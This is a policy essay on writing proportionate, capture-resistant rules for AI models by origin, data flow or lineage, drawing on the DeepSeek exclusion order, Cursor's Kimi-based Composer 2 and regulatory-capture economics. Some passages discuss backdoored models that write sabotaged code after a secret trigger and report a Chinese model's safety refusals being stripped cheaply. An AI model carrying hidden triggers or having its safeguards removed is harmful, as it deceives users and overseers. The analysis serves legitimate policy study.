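# Designing AI model provenance rules that are proportionate and hard for competitors to exploit

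## What a model provenance rule is and how a rival can exploit one

A model provenance rule is a legal restriction or duty that depends on who made an artificial intelligence (AI) model, where its users' data goes, or which earlier models its developer started from. The subject became pressing in 2026, as US companies built products on Chinese models that anyone can download. In April, two US House committees opened a joint investigation into this practice. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) describes the practice as a national security and cybersecurity risk.

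Any rule that removes a supplier from a market also helps the suppliers that remain, so they have a strong incentive to try to influence it. A rule should be proportionate, meaning that it is suited to a legitimate aim, restricts no more than that aim requires, and has costs that are not excessive relative to the aim. It should also resist capture, in which a regulated company shapes the rule or its enforcement to serve its own interest at the public's expense.

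### How one model becomes another

A language model is a program plus a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Nearly everything the model can do is stored in the weights. Some developers keep the weights private and offer a hosted model, which customers use over a network by sending every question to someone else's servers. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then run the open-weight model on computers they choose (self-hosting) or pay a third party to run it.

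A company that has a model's weights can make a derived model in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples, which adjusts the weights. Merging combines the weights of two models with the same internal structure, for instance by averaging them, and needs little computing power. Compression stores each weight with fewer digits, so the model fits on smaller machines.

In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs, so the new model acquires similar abilities without using the original's weights. US officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. The technique is routine, and developers often use it on their own models.

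Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows how these steps connect. Featherless's hosting page, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2.5* (2026), says the model was made by training an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi-K2-Base, on about 15 trillion more fragments of text and images. Moonshot released the weights in January 2026, and its download page, *Kimi K2.5*, shows a count of 5.35 million. Others soon redistributed the model. mlx-community's *Kimi K2.5* offers a copy converted to another file format, and the American chip company NVIDIA put the model on its own online service, with a release date of 26 January in NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5* (2026). The record of the model's ancestry was already thin at this stage, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* leaves the base model "undefined".

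Anysphere, the San Francisco firm that makes the AI code editor Cursor, developed the model further. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the Cursor Research Team compared possible base models on coding knowledge and on how well each predicted Cursor's own code, and chose Kimi K2.5. The team trained it on a large dataset, mostly of code, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted software tasks in simulated editor sessions and its weights were updated using a score for each attempt.

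Cursor launched the result as Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without mentioning Kimi (The Decoder, *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*, 2026). VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer called Fynn discovered the link within hours by routing the editor's traffic through a proxy and reading the model's internal name, which began "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor confirmed the link, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

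In May, Cursor shipped Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi weights. SpaceX bought Cursor in August. The editor became Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). By then, neither the model's name nor the product's indicated a link to Moonshot.

### Three triggers and three harms

Legislators can attach a rule to different points in that history. An origin rule applies because of the developer's country or controlling owner. A data-flow rule applies because of where users' data is sent, stored or accessible, whoever made the model. A lineage rule applies because of something in the chain of earlier models and training data. The same weights can fall under one rule and outside another:

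| Product | Origin rule on Chinese developers | Data-flow rule on transfers to China | Lineage rule on Chinese ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 on Moonshot's own service | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Kimi K2.5 on an American host | Applies | Does not apply if the data stays with the host | Applies |
| Kimi K2.5, self-hosted | Applies | Does not apply | Applies |
| Composer 2 | Unclear: an American company trained it last | Does not apply if the data stays with Cursor and its US hosts | Applies |

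Each trigger fits one kind of harm better than the others. If the worry is that a foreign state will read users' questions and files, where the servers are and who can access them matter most. A weights file cannot transmit anything by itself, so self-hosting removes most of this risk, although a self-hosted AI agent with internet access could still send data out.

Hidden or biased behaviour is a different matter because it sits in the weights. It can follow a model onto an American server and may survive fine-tuning, which is the argument for looking at lineage. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) lists censorship among the lawmakers' concerns, and other people fear code with deliberate weaknesses or responses that only a secret phrase triggers.

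The remaining harm is dependence on a supplier, which may raise its prices, withdraw its product or stop improving it once customers can no longer easily leave. Open weights reduce this risk because a downloaded copy keeps working, but customers still depend on the supplier for new versions.

An origin rule meant to reduce dependence on foreign models can increase dependence on domestic providers. OpenAI, which competes with Cursor in coding tools, planned to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November 2026. It extended the access without announcing an end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). In a July letter to the delivery company DoorDash, published in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committee chairmen acknowledged that Chinese open-weight models can offer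 an alternative to a small number of proprietary providers.

### When a restriction is proportionate

Courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union judge restrictions by versions of a four-step test, which works equally well on a draft rule. The government must have a legitimate aim. The measure must be able to advance that aim (suitability), and there must be no less restrictive measure that would advance it equally well (necessity). Finally, the benefit must justify the burden on the people affected (balance, or proportionality in the strict sense).

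Suppose a government bans one foreign chatbot app nationwide because the app sends conversations to a country whose intelligence services can demand them. The aim is legitimate, and the ban is suitable because people who cannot use the app send it nothing. Necessity is harder to show, because narrower measures might be enough. A ban on officials' devices alone would cover the most sensitive conversations, and a duty to keep data inside the country might protect everybody's, provided that the developer's staff abroad could not reach it. The nationwide ban is necessary only if such measures fall short. The balance test then compares the remaining risk with what ordinary users lose.

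The result can change with the aim of the ban. If the government fears slanted answers and the developer has published the weights, the ban fails the suitability test because the same model remains available under other names.

### Why a sound aim does not prevent capture

*The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) is the best-known account of how industries use regulation. Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He listed four things an industry may seek from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. A provenance rule can provide control over entry and measures against substitutes.

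Stigler's example of US oil import quotas is close to the present subject. The government defended the quotas as a matter of national defence, and they cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. He argued that if defence were the goal, a tariff would have been more economical, because the treasury would have kept the profits from restricting imports. This is in effect a necessity argument. If a government passes over a cheaper measure that would serve its stated aim, that choice is some evidence of whom the rule really serves.

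The theory has limits. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, and an anniversary essay in ProMarket counts his most famous line as an overclaim. His own data support a weaker claim. He studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, and found looser limits where railways ran longer hauls and so competed less with trucks. He also found looser limits where the roads were better, which is what a regulator protecting the roads would choose.

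A rule can also do good and still favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving that new drugs are safe and effective costs small innovators far more, relative to their means, than established companies, and the bank safety reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of the market.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains why such rules find support. Baptists backed laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers backed them because they sold illegal liquor when the shops were shut. Neither group had to deceive or even meet the other. In AI, a security official may sincerely want a foreign model banned while a competing developer wants its customers. Yandle added that regulators prefer simple, uniform rules, which leave them fewer decisions to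 get wrong and less to monitor. A ban by country is about as simple as a rule can be, so it may appeal to regulators for the same reasons.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, supplied the arithmetic. A dominant firm can gain from a rule that costs it money, provided that the rule costs its rivals enough more. With smaller rivals that follow the leader's price, a sufficient condition is:

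ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC the rise in its rivals' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), σ the dominant firm's market share, ε the responsiveness of demand to price, and εₛ the responsiveness of the rivals' supply. If σ is 60%, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2.5, the right-hand side is one half. A rule that adds 10 cents to the rivals' marginal cost is then profitable for the dominant firm as long as it adds less than 5 cents to that firm's average cost.

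Much of the cost of a provenance rule would be fixed, such as the cost of auditing each model. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs focused on variable costs. A fixed cost doesn't change the cost of the next unit, so it harms competition by driving firms out of the market or keeping them from entering.

An audit that costs $200,000 a year would be 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion, but 10% for a start-up that takes in $2 million, which may be the start-up's whole profit. If the start-up closes and half its customers move to the large company, they bring $1 million in revenue. At a 20% margin, that is $200,000 in profit, enough to cover the large company's own audit.

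### The routes open to a rival

Vague definitions let a competitor argue that a rule covers someone else. Suppose a lineage rule applied to any model that owed more than 20% of its training compute to a Chinese base. Cursor put the Kimi share of Composer 2 at about a quarter, while the newsletter writer handyai (2026) reports in *Model Drop* that Cursor's own work made up 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5. The rule would cover the older model but not the newer one, although both started from the same weights. It is also unclear what the quarter measures, since VentureBeat gives it as a share of total compute and The Decoder as a share of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A competitor could therefore influence which models the rule covers by persuading the agency to adopt a particular measure.

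A subtler way for a rival to exploit a rule is to supply the evidence for it. Officials seldom have the staff to test models, and the companies best able to find faults in a foreign model usually sell a competing one. For example, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner consulted frontier AI developers for their November 2026 report on Chinese models. Such evidence may well be accurate, but it is biased by which models the companies choose to test and which results they present.

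A company that helps write the technical standard can also make its existing practice the legal minimum. Salop and Scheffman noted that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm behind it. Yandle mentions an early case, in which London weavers obtained a provision in the Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the realm to match London's dimensions. Similarly, a provenance rule might require signed records in a format that only one company's tools produce.

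An investigation is useful to a rival whatever its result, because answering a complaint costs much more than making one. The committees that wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April asked for details of the companies' Chinese models, the reasons for choosing them and any communications with the providers. A small company would need lawyers to answer such a request, and its customers might leave before the investigation reached any finding.

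Exemptions favor firms with the staff to apply for them. If a ban allows waivers for products that are hard to replace, a large incumbent can document its hardship and carry on while smaller competitors comply in full. Small firms can also have the advantage, as in Stigler's example of oil quotas, where the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. In either case, the outcome depends on political strength and hardly at all on the product's security risk.

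Policymakers and their advisers have taken three broad positions on how to write provenance rules with these dangers in view. Some would exclude models by the developer's country. Others would control data and use, whatever the origin, and a third camp would require developers to disclose, in a form that outsiders can verify, what they built a model from. They part on five questions:

- Does a developer's country predict how its model behaves?
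- Can anyone define and prove a model's ancestry?
- What did earlier exclusions, of the Chinese telecoms maker Huawei and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, achieve, and at what cost?
- Who gains when a government excludes a supplier?
- How far can courts and procedures restrain the power to exclude?

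## The case for excluding models by the developer's country

Supporters of an origin rule want the government to bar a model from sensitive systems, and in some versions from the market, if its developer answers to a hostile state. In American debate, that state is nearly always China. The leading advocates are two House Republicans: John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee. They argue that a company under Chinese law cannot refuse its government, and that whatever it trained into a model stays there when an American firm downloads the weights. They add that low prices lead customers to rely on Chinese suppliers, and that the longer the government waits, the more it will pay to remove the models.

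### Power over the developer

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. In its 2026 order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote that the Chinese legal system "permits extensive authority to government cyber and intelligence functions" to reach into private companies' infrastructure (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). Supporters of excluding models by country argue that a developer's good intentions offer little protection, because an honest company would receive the same demands as a dishonest one and have no more choice about complying. They therefore base the rule on the developer's country rather than on each company's conduct.

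The argument is strongest for hosted models, since Chinese officials could demand customers' data at any time while the service is running. To influence an open-weight model, they would have to make the developer alter it before release, because neither the state nor the developer can reach copies running on other people's computers. China can lawfully shape models at that stage. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and a developer that sells at home and publishes its weights abroad has little reason to train two versions.

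In their foreword to a House Homeland Security Committee report of 20 November 2026, the chairmen wrote that a company adopting a model "also brings in the influence of those who developed and trained it". By influence they mean priorities and assumptions as well as sabotage. They also worry that anyone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

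Supporters also doubt that buyers will protect themselves. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies and utilities will always ignore security for a lower initial cost. A firm that picks a cheap model keeps the whole saving, while its customers or the country bear much of the damage if something goes wrong. That justifies some government action, but it does not settle whether the action should depend on the developer's country.

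### The House committees' inquiry

The November report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, is the fullest official statement of the case for excluding models by the developer's country. The two committees sent letters to Airbnb and Anysphere in April and added DoorDash to their investigation during the summer. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) lists consumer platforms, enterprise software and systems with access to sensitive data among its subjects. Over seven months, the committees obtained company documents and internal evaluation records and received classified briefings.

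Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model family, on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash reported that its staff had downloaded or tested models from six or more Chinese developers, and that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and serving for each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) covers roughly the first 20 of the House report's 50 pages and found no accusation in them that Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor had broken a law.

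The committees reached five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of that use is hard to track because a download requires no contract. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year.
2. Companies choose these models for their cost, their near-frontier performance and the freedom to customise them. The best American open-weight model placed tenth in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones.
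3. Much of the Chinese developers' apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. The committees rely here on an advisory of 8 September 2026 from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a part of DHS), which accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.
4. Beijing promotes open weights deliberately, with state policy and money behind them, in order to make other countries dependent.
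5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and their behaviour may differ from that of other models in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

These findings do not all support the same remedy. The distillation finding concerns theft from American developers. Excluding the resulting models would punish the theft, but it would not make Airbnb's support desk safer, and it would mainly benefit the companies whose models the Chinese developers copied. Some of those companies may have been among the frontier developers the committees consulted.

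The evidence on cyberattacks also gives little support to limiting purchases. The committees describe a new model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer already on the US trade blacklist, that can build complete software exploits without help. According to Bot Mutiny, the model's safeguards originally refused about 95% of harmful requests, and an estimated $4,400 of work cut that to between 3% and 6%. The chairmen's foreword also cites breaches at several large South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These dangers are serious, but criminals can download the weights whether or not American companies may use them, so these cases are an argument for better defences.

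Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the committees concede a model hosted on American servers is much less likely to pass users' data straight to China. That leaves an origin rule to address the risks of hidden behaviour and dependence.

The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also propose a model provenance standard, an AI bill of materials (an inventory of the base models, datasets and tools behind a product) and systematic testing of Chinese models. Airbnb could apparently keep using Qwen for ordinary customer support under these bans, so they are much narrower than the chairmen's rhetoric.

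The committees would also fund an American open-weight initiative. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes their examination of whether American companies have to choose between expensive or proprietary US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Congress had already advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). American open models would make an origin rule much less costly for users. But funding them would be a subsidy, the first item on Stigler's list of what industries seek from the state, so its terms would need as much scrutiny as the ban's.

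### Dependence and the price of waiting

The dependence argument is that China is selling AI cheaply now to gain power over its customers later. The chairmen note that China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Some of these developers have begun to issue licences that require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

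In October 2026 the Chinese government published a draft that would add AI technologies to its export-control list. Supporters of exclusion can read this as confirmation that depending on Chinese models is risky. If Beijing adopts the draft and officials treat publishing weights abroad as an export, a developer such as Alibaba might need permission to release its next model to American users. The government could refuse permission or use it as leverage in a trade dispute.

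The threat applies mainly to future versions, since Airbnb could keep running its existing copy of Qwen. An American ban would immediately cut users off from new versions, and would usually stop them from using their existing copies too. Supporters of a ban answer that a planned switch to another model is cheaper than a forced one.

Whether that is true depends on how fast the cost of leaving grows. Let R be the cost of removing the models today, B the benefit that users would have had from keeping them until the danger becomes clear, p the probability that removal will prove necessary, and L the cost of a late removal, including any damage done in the meantime. Removing the models now is the better choice if:

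R + B < p × L

Suppose R is $10 million, B is $20 million and L is $100 million. Early removal costs $30 million, so it pays if the probability is above 30%. If L is only $25 million, early removal never pays, because waiting costs at most $25 million.

The chairmen argue that L is large. They compare Chinese models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Rural carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen also cite drones from the Chinese maker DJI, which American police forces, farmers and utilities had come to rely on by December 2025, when the federal government restricted new foreign-made drone models.

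DoorDash's evidence suggests the opposite for most uses. The company estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Changing a model often means pointing a program at a different file and testing it again, whereas replacing equipment on a phone mast requires sending an engineer to the site. The chairmen's argument about tracing is stronger, because a company can find every Huawei radio it owns by looking but may not know that a supplier's software contains a renamed Qwen model. If finding models is what becomes more expensive over time, an early inventory would avoid much of that cost, even if the government postponed the ban.

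### How DHS excluded DeepSeek

The DeepSeek order shows how the US government excludes an AI supplier. Its legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which set up a council of federal officials to judge whether a supplier endangers national security. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes the process. The council can take referrals from inside or outside the government, so a competitor could in principle start a case. It reviews public and non-public information and makes a recommendation. The Department of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Department of Defense for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

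In DeepSeek's case the council recommended exclusion, and DHS issued Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 in the name of its secretary, Markwayne Mullin, with an original release date of 24 July 2026. The order directs civilian agencies to immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and to immediately remove their products from agency systems or seek an exception. It does not cover national security systems. It also does not stop private businesses or individuals in the United States from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

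Nagle (2026) reports in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* that the public learned of the order in October. The Department of Homeland Security filed its notice nearly three months after the date on the order, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026). The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the notice on 20 October as notice 2026-21447.

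The delay matters because agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to request an exception in writing. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication, though DHS did not explain in the notice how the 60 days relate to the July date. Agencies may have received the order in July, but a software company with a DeepSeek model in its product would have had no public notice of the rule while its customers could still request an exception. Agencies had to give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function, and CISA decided each request.

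DHS's reasons mostly concern the hosted service. DeepSeek's servers are in China, it collects personal information when users create accounts, and it may track their devices. Prompts that officials or contractors type into its applications could reach the Chinese state. DHS also cited security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The order's footnotes cite the company's privacy policy, a House select committee report and a security firm's analysis of the app. Only one of the stated risks, that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", applies to a copy running on an American server.

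Yet the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This would include a model that a contractor fine-tunes from DeepSeek's weights and runs in Virginia for a federal agency. No prompt goes to China and no official opens a DeepSeek account, so almost none of the stated reasons apply. Malware in the usual sense would be in the code or file format that comes with the weights, and a careful engineer can replace both. The remaining risk is hidden behaviour in the weights, which DHS mentioned only as a possibility. The order is suitable and probably necessary for the app, but DHS has given much weaker grounds for including the contractor's model.

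The wording is also loose enough for competitors to exploit. "Developed using" clearly covers a product that contains a DeepSeek model, but it might also cover a model distilled from DeepSeek's outputs, or ordinary software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help. A company bidding for a federal contract could tell the agency that a competitor's product falls under one of these broader readings, and the competitor would have to prove how it wrote its code.

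### Other bans, in force and proposed

Congress acted against DeepSeek before DHS did. A law passed in December 2025 targeted the use of DeepSeek's models in the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny summarises. The provisions were part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which also directs the Department of Defense to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and bars contractors from using it in their work for the department.

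Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would extend exclusion from one company to whole countries. As introduced in June 2025, the bill would have the council created by FASCSA list AI products from companies controlled by foreign adversaries, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Agencies could not buy or use a listed product without an exception, and a company could get off the list by showing that it did not belong there. The bill was not yet law on 19 October 2026, when Moolenaar said in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) that it would ban all foreign adversary AI models from federal IT systems if passed.

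A narrower Senate proposal, in CongressDocket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, covers the DeepSeek application and successors from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it, or from any entity High Flyer owns. Its scope is clear, but it would not cover Alibaba or Moonshot. A country list would cover all of these companies, but applying it requires determining who controls a company, which is harder. A senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia, according to a story carried by the Miami Herald. A developer could try the same to escape a country list.

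States acted faster, mostly against DeepSeek. The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* required state employees and contractors to delete DeepSeek's applications from government devices by 12 February 2025, weeks after the company became famous. It also barred anyone from using them over the state's wireless networks. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) also records early executive action in Texas and New York. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills that also covered other Chinese models on state devices. These device bans fit their purpose well, because the risk of an official typing confidential material into a foreign app is clear and the official loses little by using another app.

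| Measure | Trigger | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence authorisation act, fiscal 2026 | DeepSeek and its owner | Defence and intelligence agencies, defence contractors | Law since December 2025 |
| DHS order #2026-01 | DeepSeek, its affiliates and products built on its models | Federal civilian agencies | Issued July 2026, published October 2026 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Control by a foreign adversary | Federal agencies | Still a bill on 19 October 2026 |
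| Virginia's EO 46 | DeepSeek applications | State executive agencies, their contractors and users of state networks | Removal deadline February 2025 |

Some supporters would extend the exclusion beyond government procurement. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) urged the department to use its powers over information technology to clear American supply chains of Chinese and other adversary products that are "shown to have the potential to introduce security vulnerabilities". Almost any complex software has that potential, so in practice a product's country of origin would decide whether it was excluded. A power this wide would also be far more valuable to competitors than a procurement ban, because it would cover the whole private market.

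### The reply to the charge of bluntness

Critics object that an origin rule treats a small Chinese translation model on an isolated laptop like a chatbot that sends government files to Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, and does nothing about a dangerous model from a friendly country. Supporters accept some unfairness in exchange for speed, because developers release models faster than officials can examine them. Chen (2026), in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, notes that news of the DHS order came a couple of days after DeepSeek released its latest model. Because the order names the company, it covered the new model automatically, whereas a process that judged each model separately would have had to start again.

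Even an order against one company was slow. DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, and DHS acted 18 months later, while other Chinese developers remained outside the order. Supporters see this as a reason for Congress to exclude models by country in a single statute. Slow testing was one cause of delay, and diplomacy was another. The Miami Herald carried a Reuters report in June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist in 2025. The administration held back publication to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Officials can put off a listing for diplomatic reasons whenever the law leaves them the choice. A statute would remove some of that discretion, but it would also limit their power to make exceptions quickly when a ban does more harm than good.

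The other part of the reply is that tests can miss hidden triggers. Suppose a developer trained a model to write sabotaged code only after it sees five particular fragments of text in order. With a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible sequences. A laboratory that tried a billion a day would need more than 800 billion years to try them all. Testers have better methods than guessing at random, but no method proves that a model contains no such trigger. The committees cite research that found weaker code from some Chinese models when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics, which at least suggests that odd triggers occur.

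This reasoning also applies to models from outside China. A disgruntled employee or a poisoned dataset could plant the same trigger in an American model, and testers would have the same trouble finding it. Supporters have to add that a Chinese model is more likely to contain one, because China's government has both a motive to plant it and the legal power to require it. This is plausible, and it matters most where a single failure would be very harmful, as in a power grid's control system. It matters much less for a tool that drafts restaurant descriptions for a person to check before anyone else sees them.

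An origin rule also depends on knowing which models a product uses. An official can see DeepSeek's name on a contract, but Composer 2 did not carry the name of Moonshot, whose model it was built on. Without a duty to disclose base models, a ban would fall hardest on companies that are open about theirs, while a competitor that kept quiet could go on selling.

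## The case for controlling data and use, whatever the origin

Another camp would leave the developer's country out of the law and restrict harmful practices by any supplier, such as sending patients' records to a server that a foreign state can search or letting untested software run a water pump. Such a rule would cover DeepSeek's app and an American company that stored its customers' conversations in Shanghai. It would not cover an American firm that ran DeepSeek's weights in Virginia, unless the firm used them for something sensitive.

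### One prompt by three routes

Suppose a clerk at an Ohio hospital pastes a discharge note into a chatbot and asks for a version the patient can understand. The note contains a name, a diagnosis and a list of drugs. The chatbot runs the same DeepSeek weights in each of the following cases.

If the clerk uses DeepSeek's own app, the phone encrypts the note and sends it to the company's servers in China, along with account and device details. Encryption protects the note only in transit, because the server has to decrypt it for the model to process. DeepSeek then has a copy that it can keep, pass to a contractor or add to its training data, and Chinese officials can demand it.

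If the hospital buys access from an American host, the note goes to a data centre in, say, Virginia. The host runs its own copy of DeepSeek's weights there, so DeepSeek receives no data from the request. The host can still read the note, log it, lose it to hackers or hand it over under an American court order. The hospital also needs to know where the processing happens, since some resellers send each request to whichever provider is cheapest at that moment, which for a DeepSeek model may be DeepSeek itself. A contract that names the place of processing and every subcontractor would close this gap for any model, Chinese or American.

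If a technician copies the weights from a drive to a computer with no network connection, the note never leaves the building. A thief could take the computer, but the hospital runs the same risk with its patient database.

An origin rule treats these routes alike, although the patient's exposure differs greatly between them. The clerk gets the same answer by any route, though, so if DeepSeek had trained the model to give bad advice about one drug, the offline computer would show the same bad advice as the app.

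### What the data regulators did about DeepSeek

Privacy regulators have already applied the data half of this position to DeepSeek, and South Korea went furthest. The app appeared there in January 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* reports that the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the national privacy regulator, announced an inquiry on 7 February. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* recounts that investigators found the app silently connecting to servers of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. The commission expected repairs to take a long time and recommended a pause. Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* reports that DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on 15 February.

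On 23 April the commission adopted findings that the app had sent device and network details, and everything users typed, to ByteDance's cloud platform, Volcano (Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* gives the fullest account). DeepSeek said it used the platform to fix security weaknesses and improve the interface. The commission replied that neither purpose required users' prompts. DeepSeek broke the law by neither obtaining consent for the transfers nor disclosing them. It had also published its privacy policy only in Chinese and English, offered no way to refuse the use of prompts for training, and not checked users' ages, though it claimed not to collect data from children under 14.

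For clear violations, the commission recommended that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for overseas transfers, immediately destroy the prompts it had sent to Volcano and publish its policy in Korean. If DeepSeek accepted within ten days, these recommendations would count as a corrective order, with a progress report due within 60 days. Where the violation was less clear, the commission suggested improvements, such as strengthening security and appointing a representative in Korea.

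By then DeepSeek had added a training opt-out and an age check. It had also stopped sending prompts to Volcano, on 10 March according to Asia Business Daily or 10 April according to The Express Tribune. It said it had never collected users' typing rhythms, which its early policy listed, and it corrected the policy. Downloads resumed on 28 April, although Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes its acceptance of the recommendations as partial. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

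The PIPC enforces the same law against American companies. IAPP notes that it fined Meta 21.6 billion won in November 2024 for inferring users' religious and political views to target advertisements without separate consent. The PIPC's chairman distinguished the app from the model. In Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws*, he calls companies' use of open-source models "something to be encouraged", as long as agencies watch for security problems.

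Italy acted sooner, and without an agreement. Its data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 to ask what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored them in China. The companies behind the app answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante used the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to order them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, and opened an investigation. The order did not give DeepSeek a short list of fixes. To return lawfully, it would first have to accept that the GDPR applied to it, as it does to foreign companies serving people in the EU.

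In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending data to China or meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers, which require safeguards that keep protection close to the European level. DeepSeek did none of these things. On 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to examine such notices and decide on them. Google said at the time that it was evaluating the notice. The procedure is a poor model for a rule that competitors should not be able to exploit, because it left the decision on a Chinese chatbot to two American companies, one of which sells a rival chatbot.

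These cases suggest that a data rule can change a supplier's conduct when the supplier wants the market and accepts the regulator's authority. Otherwise the regulator can only block the service or appeal to the app stores. Privacy law also leaves a gap. The Korean remedy allowed transfers abroad on a proper legal basis, but a user's consent does not limit what Chinese officials can demand once the data arrive.

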